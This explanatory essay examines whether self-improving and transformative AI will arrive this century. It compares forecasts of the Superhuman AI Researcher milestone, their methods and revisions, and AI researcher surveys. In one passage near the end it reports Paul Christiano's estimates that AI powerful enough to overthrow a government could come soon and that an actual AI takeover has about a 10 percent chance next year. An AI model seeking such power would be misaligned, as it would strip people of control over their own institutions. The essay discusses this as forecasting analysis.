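# Will Self-Improving and Transformative AI Arrive This Century? The Assumptions Behind AI Scenarios

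## The three assumptions and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make more capable AI, which in turn helps make AI that is more capable still. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many scenarios for the future of AI assume that AI will improve itself (the self-improvement assumption), that it will transform the world before 2100 (the transformation assumption), and that no catastrophe will interrupt its development first (the no-interruption assumption).

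The three assumptions are separate, though they are easy to confuse because each leads into the next in the most familiar story. Suppose that in 2031 a company's AI takes over all of the company's AI research, and each model builds a better one. If the gains show up mainly in writing and testing AI software, while hospitals, courts and building sites carry on much as before, then AI has improved itself without transforming the world. Or suppose that humans go on doing nearly all of the research that matters, and the resulting systems spread through the economy over sixty years, as electric motors spread through factories. By 2090 the change might match the industrial revolution, with hardly any self-improvement behind it. In either case, a pandemic could halt AI development for five years and delay the outcome by five years, still within the century. And even without a catastrophe this century,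 AI could level off as a very good office tool.

### How "recursive self-improvement" got its meanings

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what design principles they would use.

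Good also expected the machine by 2000. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) listed this date alongside Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's early estimate of 2021 (which Yudkowsky later dropped), and Ray Kurzweil's 2030 for human-level AI. Chalmers took the argument seriously but gave the dates much less weight. Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would be surprising, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. This position is consistent because Good's reasoning describes a mechanism without fixing a year. The failed forecast for 2000 is therefore evidence against Good's timing but not against the mechanism.

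Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tentatively trace the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons why AIs might pass the human level very quickly, along with extra hardware and the speed of transistors relative to neurons. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program that rewrites itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, keep close to that idea. For them, RSI means that a system improves its capacity to improve, not only its performance at some task. They borrow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak RSI, where a system tunes its performance within a fixed algorithmic framework with diminishing returns, and strong RSI, where the method of improvement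 itself gets better. They consider nearly all of today's self-improving language models examples of weak RSI.

The companies that build AI now use the phrase for an entire research operation rather than one program editing its own code, and usage has become inconsistent. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement (RSI). By this standard, RSI has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published soon afterwards, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "We are not there yet". Anthropic had not changed its mind between the two texts, which use the term for different things.

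The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term RSI very inclusively. It covers everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some fixed multiple or quickly fizzle out. This wide sense is more useful, provided that a writer says each time how much of the work humans still do. But in this sense the self-improvement assumption is already true and supports very little, so a scenario that relies on self-improvement needs a stronger assumption.

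### From a helpful tool to an explosion

AI can help with AI research without making progress keep accelerating. Suppose AI lets a laboratory's staff do their research twice as fast, and the speedup stays at that level. Progress then doubles in speed once and continues at the new rate.

Full automation requires more. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research *automatable* once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Research can be automatable before a company has automated it, because new methods spread slowly and a regulator may require human involvement.

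Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. The definition holds human labour fixed rather than setting it to zero, so this acceleration could in principle start while people are still doing AI research. An intelligence explosion usually means a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by RSI, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord, who studies the mathematics of such growth, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen; a model with that property will stop fitting reality before that point.

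Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from full automation. The problem is that this inference relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers gives a simple example of how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, those gains never exceed about 21 percent, however many generations follow. AI does all of the research in this example and every machine is better than its maker, but the improvements still dwindle. Research may also be limited by something other than intelligence. If an experiment ties up scarce chips for a month, for example, even a cleverer researcher has to wait for it to finish.

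The fact that AI now helps to build AI is weak evidence for an explosion, though none of this rules one out. Whether one happens depends on how strongly each round of improvement contributes to the next, which researchers have to measure.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration would settle the self-improvement assumption but leave the transformation assumption partly open. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work depends on. The narrow capabilities could accelerate alone. Chalmers had made the same point more generally, arguing that an explosion in one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, would raise another ability only to the extent that the two correlate. He thought such a link more likely for scientific ability than for happiness.

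### Names for the milestones

Forecasters usually predict milestones rather than "self-improvement" or "transformation", and the milestones differ more than their names suggest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, covers most of the general-purpose milestones. The milestones inside an AI company come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Automated Coder appears in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the Superhuman AI Researcher in a later update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

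| Term | What has to be true | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Coding at an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | AI research |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level | General ability |
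| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | General ability and cost |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | General ability |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Effect on the world |

The definitions are less settled than a table makes them look. Sarma and colleagues give two for HLMI. One requires machines to outperform humans at every task. The other, from an older survey, sets a much lower bar, requiring only that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

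Automated Coder and SAR also differ more than their names suggest. A company might no longer need human programmers but still depend heavily on humans to choose which experiments to run. SAR covers choosing experiments as well as coding, so it is the milestone most relevant to the self-improvement assumption. It does not require AI to do other work such as medicine, law or plumbing.

Unlike the other terms, transformative AI is defined by the size of AI's effect. Holden Karnofsky, who defined it in 2016 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left open what the machines can do. Later modellers often specify a measurable effect, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Nobody can establish that an AI is transformative by testing it in a laboratory. A system well short of AGI might qualify if enough people used it, while a TED-AI that never left its maker's servers and changed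 nothing outside them would not.

### A capability exists, people deploy it, society changes

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as one. A capability *exists* when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when the capability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

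Their example is a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both predictions can be correct, because they are about different events. A laboratory could have a system in 2030 that can do most economically valuable work. At first the system would be expensive to run, and the company would keep it in-house while lawyers and safety staff argued about its release. Then customers would have to reorganise their offices around it, insurers would have to decide who pays for its mistakes, and professional bodies would have to decide what it may sign. If all that took fifteen years, the major labor impact would not come until 2045.

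The evidence on whether fifteen years is realistic is mixed. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But software needs no new wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. They advise against assuming that the old delays will hold. That seems right, but trying a chatbot is a rather shallow kind of deployment, and ChatGPT's user count is weak evidence of how quickly firms will reorganize around AI.

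Sorting predictions by stage removes only some disagreements. People who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast states how probable an event is by a given date. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast when he told Axios that there is a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. A scenario is a course of events that follows from stated assumptions, and it doesn't need to include a probability. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classes scenarios as conditional predictions. It gives roughly the example that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will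 follow. Someone can accept that prediction and still think such an AI is impossible.

The best-known recent scenario shows how the two get mixed up. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrated the arrival of superhuman AI month by month and aimed for predictive accuracy. Yet they called the story one of many possible futures and gave it two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", that start from roughly the same premises and cannot both happen. Many readers took the title as a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal, or single likeliest, year. Their medians, the years by which they thought superhuman AI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The mode can fall well before the median when the possible dates stretch far into the future.

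Forecasts also have conditions, often in parentheses. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", meaning no major pause or limit chosen by companies or governments. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing if another is true. The overall probability must also include the case where a slowdown happens. If, to use invented numbers, SAR has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20 percent, then the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 50 percent. Anyone who gives 60 percent as the overall chance is assuming that there will be no slowdown.

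Conditional statements are still useful. Defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts in the same way. They also point out that a government can learn little from a probability estimate alone, such as 20 percent, about whether a given policy would change that probability.

### What "this century" demands

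From 2026 to the end of the century is about 74 years. Clark's date of 2028 for AI building its successor could be half a century too early and the event would still happen this century, so a good argument against the 2028 date may not be an argument against 2100. The choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's optimism does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for HLMI was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", which requires deployment as well as ability, was 2116, sixteen years after the end of the century.

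The no-interruption assumption rules out only catastrophic interruptions, which are wars, pandemics, collapses or similar events that stop AI development or delay it for a long time. Chalmers argued that superintelligence would come "absent defeaters", and named disasters, disinclination and active prevention, of which this assumption covers only disasters. A scenario that rules out catastrophes can still include a deliberate slowdown, such as one agreed by treaty, or another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls because, say, the methods stop working or credit becomes scarce.

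The assumption also has to hold only until the AI in question arrives. How likely it is to hold depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, and on the number of years until the AI arrives. That is four years for someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 and sixty-four for someone who expects it in 2090.

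## The view that self-improving AI arrives within a few years

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research next year. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Neither milestone alone would make the transformation assumption true.

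Lifland and colleagues start their case with how fast AI is progressing now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI by itself now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. For example, if progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, which brings the old pace of 1 up to 1.7.

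The 1.7 applies to overall AI progress, which is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, which faster employees don't add. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, used a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate that researchers would have to work about seven times as fast to speed up overall progress about 1.6-fold.

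Unlike I. J. Good's argument, the forecast for SAR doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues calculate that SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027 even if AI never speeds up research more than it does today, and any further acceleration would bring the date forward. Someone who expects SAR in the 2030s has to believe either that progress will soon slow down or that the current measurements are badly wrong.

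Recent forecasting history also favours this view. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by a METR researcher, found that forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January were much too conservative about software engineering after only a month. These results count against dismissing early dates as hype, but they don't show that people are underestimating SAR in particular, since a forecaster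 can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate progress in research judgement.

### Six methods and their dates

Lifland and colleagues compared six ways of estimating when SAR will arrive.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research judgement, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
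| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of benchmark score | The growing help that research gets from each point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress that feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

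Research taste is the judgement used to choose which idea to test, design the experiment and interpret the result. SAR requires both research taste and coding. The method extends the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line until AI's taste is good enough. The two dates come from doing this with and without allowing for uncertainty about the parameters.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI's research taste is already good. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. However, those are the easiest research decisions to score, and nobody can yet verify a judgment about whether a line of research will produce useful results in two years.

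Labour uplift is how many times faster people work with AI. The August update shows how to extrapolate it, using coding as the example. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the member of the group who expects SAR soonest, put coding uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. With that doubling time, the same calculation gives November 2027.

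In November the group applied an exponential of this kind to self-reported uplift and got the latest of its six dates. It thinks the true date could be earlier, because uplift may grow faster than an exponential, or later, because staff may overrate the help they get.

Tadepalli thinks they overrate it a great deal. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs like this, and Tadepalli calculates from their answers that frontier models make them about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI's question compared frontier models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The true number is probably somewhere between 1.3 and seven, a range too wide to help much in choosing between 2027 and 2029.

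The automation-levels method uses a graph published by Anthropic that shows how the company's research and development tasks have moved from one level of automation to the next. Like the previous two methods, it leaves out any speedup from automation itself. It also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which could easily be false because companies tend to automate the easy things first.

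The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The group reasons that each new point on this scale must recently have increased uplift by more than the point before, and it extends that growth in a straight line. The result depends on how much AI was helping a year ago. If the staff reports are accurate, AI was already useful then, the trend since has been gentler, and SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the speed-up has happened since, the trend is steeper, and SAR arrives in July.

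Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year, so SAR would have to come before that. The prediction holds only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps accelerating progress without more chips. People who expect later dates often doubt this, so the method gives them little reason to change their minds.

The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress using many uncertain parameters, and running it repeatedly with different values produces a wide range of possible futures. In November, without changing the model, the group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by that month. Half of those runs reached SAR by February 2027, three months after the post.

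This date is earlier than the simple extrapolation of research taste suggests because the surviving runs usually start with better AI and because the full model lets automation speed up further progress. In the median case, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The case for February weakened when the group added one more data point, that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May. The dates moved later because most runs that reach a 1.7-fold speedup in November are growing faster than a rise from 1.2 in May would imply.

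The six dates differ mainly because the methods make different assumptions about AI's current research taste, how fast its help has been growing, and whether that help will speed up further progress. The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the staff reports, the automation graph and the 1.7 figure all describe a single company, Anthropic. If something about Anthropic's past year was unusual, most of the methods will be wrong for the same reason.

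### The forecasts moved later, then earlier

The group's forecasts have changed a lot since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The *Timelines Forecast* behind that scenario predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the engineering side of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. One method projected the growth of AI's time horizon, the time humans need for the hardest tasks AI can do. The model gave December 2028. Eli Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 had been the better guess.

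In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it had fully automated coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

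Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. On the measures they could quantify, AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At the slower pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, after more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

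In April 2026, the forecasts began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, and moved its medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. This was partly because data showed time horizons growing faster than the group had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also made a judgement call, reducing the time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

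That number was always hard to defend, and in the August update Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They gave more weight to coding uplift and added a method based on revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so they extended this trend to the revenue they guessed a company with an Automated Coder would have. The forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. At that point he gave even odds of SAR before 2029.

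Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives another reason to distrust time horizons. He compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. The same problem affects the November update, because METR's estimate of the acceleration also starts from benchmark scores.

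### What the under-4-percent surprise means

Less than three months before the November update, the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, implied a less than 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. The group then concluded that AI had reached that speedup.

The model may have been too slow, but the 1.7 may also be too high, and its low prior probability is a reason to suspect this. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were between 1.3-fold and threefold. If it is 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI is speeding up progress only about 1.24-fold, which is close to the figure for May. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, a public curve supports the estimate that benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast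 as before, but much less public evidence supports the 80 percent or the 1.7. Anyone who thought 1.7 very unlikely in August should move their estimate towards it after a noisy measurement, but probably not all the way.

The filtered model keeps only the small share of runs that had reached 1.7, which have the most extreme parameters. February 2027 is a sensible median if those parameters were right all along. But if the model was missing something, the surviving runs matched November by accident and are of little use for predicting what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong and could not reach strong conclusions. February 2027 therefore deserves less weight than the dates from the simpler methods, even though it comes from the most sophisticated one.

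A more basic problem is that for most of this period nobody had a good measurement of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it. The value of this speed-up can move the forecast by years. It surprised the group in November, and it was also behind much of the delay in December 2025. In August the group still graded AI's contribution to research much further behind the *AI 2027* schedule than its other measures. In November it graded the same contribution five months ahead, because a reconstruction of the scenario doesn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 until about April 2027. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months or at least one of those grades was wrong.

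The method has not been reliable to within a year or two, and it has erred in both directions. Kokotajlo was reassured in August that different methods agreed, but the forecast still changed substantially in November. The group publishes its misses, which is more than most forecasters do, and admits that it may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views. A two-year error matters a great deal to a company deciding what to do in 2027, but hardly matters to the question of whether AI will improve itself this century.

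Over a longer period, Kokotajlo has predicted technology better than politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Cleo Nardo, 2026) found that the technical predictions in his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, including the progression from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, while the political and cultural predictions mostly did not. This is a problem for a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, because whether one happens is a political question.

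### Other forecasts of early arrival

Several other people expect something dramatic within a few years, but few of them are forecasting SAR. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He means AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, which is a much higher bar than SAR. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his lower estimate for an actual takeover. The two estimates are compatible because an AI that could overthrow a government might not try.

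Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He had been arguing this for a year and a half when he repeated it in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

Some forecasts differ less than one would expect from the public argument. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil put it at around 20 percent. Both thought that even the lower chance was high enough to require a serious plan.

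Anthropic had already predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but judged it unlikely to come true. A company that sells AI has reasons to sound optimistic, so its forecasts deserve a discount, though Todd's evidence suggests a small one.

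### Why SAR in 2027 may be less likely than not

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He therefore differs from the AI Futures Project by about a year, and he thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence no significant chance of arriving in 2027.

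Mowshowitz's main reason is that past observations are noisy and exponentials magnify small errors. The calculation for coding uplift supports this, since changing the doubling time from five months to 3.5 moved the Automated Coder's predicted arrival by half a year. He also thinks people are overreacting to a single METR report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and anyone who believed them should have updated earlier. If the report mostly confirmed what was already public, it can't justify suddenly treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

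That seems right to me as a matter of evidence, with one qualification.

 

Outside confirmation still adds some evidence when the original claims come from companies with products to sell, so a modest update towards 2027 was reasonable even for people who had followed the companies' statements closely.

The forecast for TED-AI is less well supported than the one for SAR. Tadepalli notes that the AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so any evidence of faster AI research brings both dates forward. People who expect later dates usually dispute this step, arguing that AI will need data from other fields that research inside an AI company cannot supply. Christiano disagrees, arguing that humans could have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. METR measured progress on AI research at one AI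 company, but its estimate doesn't support either side.

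## The view that transformative AI arrives this century but later

In surveys, AI researchers usually give even odds that human-level AI will arrive by around the middle of the century, decades later than the AI Futures Project expects. The timing questions are about what machines will be able to do, regardless of whether people or other AI systems build them, so the answers are poor evidence about self-improvement. They are better evidence for the assumption that AI will be transformative, although people would still have to use such machines widely first.

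### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, the latest survey took place in December 2024, and its 2026 report is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The method changes little from one survey to the next, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, up from two in earlier years. To avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people worried about AI risk, it paid people to respond and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 percent took part, 2,778 researchers in all. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published their answers, which are the source of the figures below.

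The survey asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour is reached when they can do the same for every occupation. The published medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

The 69-year gap is strange because the questions are almost the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap doesn't measure how slowly AI will spread through the economy, because both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay but conflicts with that instruction.

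Adamczewski (2024) points out two other differences in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers for AI Impacts. Respondents estimated dates for several particular occupations before the question about full automation, which may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. And only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Neither seems big enough to explain the 69-year gap. More likely, many researchers had no settled date and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

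The form of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was within a given number of years.

| Milestone | Median answers when asked for years | Median answers when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
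| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The even-odds date for HLMI is 2043 when the question asks for a year and 2063 in the other form. This 20-year gap is larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give as usual for such framing effects. Asking for a year may produce earlier dates because it implies that HLMI will arrive at some point. The published medians combine answers to both forms.

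Individual researchers also disagree widely. Among those who named a year by which they gave HLMI even odds, the middle 70 percent of answers ranged from seven to 50 years away. For full automation, they ranged from 20 to 200 years away.

### From the answers to a probability by 2100

AI Impacts combined thousands of answers into one forecast by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the years themselves would be misleading, because a few enormous answers raised the mean for a 50% chance of HLMI to 1,310 years.

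With this method, Adamczewski finds that the chance of HLMI reaches 20 percent in 2031, 50 percent in 2047 and 80 percent in 2110, so it is a little under 80 percent by 2100. The chance of full automation reaches 20 percent in 2051 and 50 percent in 2110, slightly before the published date, so it is a little under 50 percent by 2100. It does not reach 80 percent until 2843, because people who gave full automation almost no chance lower the average.

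Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions and take the median probability for each year. This gives 20 percent by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103, which again puts the chance by 2100 just under 80 percent. But he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and the choice makes a large difference. A median ignores how extreme the sceptics are, so the pooled probability can be high even when a sizeable minority thinks the event very unlikely.

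Such a minority exists. For 2103, the middle half of the pooled forecasts ran from 25 percent to 100 percent. On full automation by 2100, the answers form one cluster near 0 percent and another near 100 percent. The average is almost 50 percent, but hardly anyone in either cluster gave an answer close to that, so the average doesn't mean that AI researchers generally see even odds.

The HLMI date is also better known. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that quoted at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Quoting 2047 as the experts' view is incomplete without the 2116 date from the same survey.

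### How the dates have moved

The HLMI date barely moved between the 2016 survey, which put it at 2061, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which put it at 2059. It then came forward by about 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for full automation came forward by 48 years, from 2164. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept the questions nearly identical, so new wording can't explain the change. Recruiting researchers from more venues might explain some of it.

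An older survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave similar dates. It polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and their median answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some date between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It used the older, easier definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. Researchers have been naming the 2040s for over a decade, though for a time their estimates moved to about 2060. The 2040s may be a good guess, or "in about 30 years" may be what people say about a technology they expect to see but can't yet plan for, since the 2012 answers can't have been based on language models.

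### A panel that forecasts every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks roughly the same people new questions every month. It includes superforecasters and a broader range of experts than the AI Impacts surveys do. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists, 57 worked in industry and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

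The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the median probability that it does, gives an overall forecast of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The probability reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This forecast is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their confidence.

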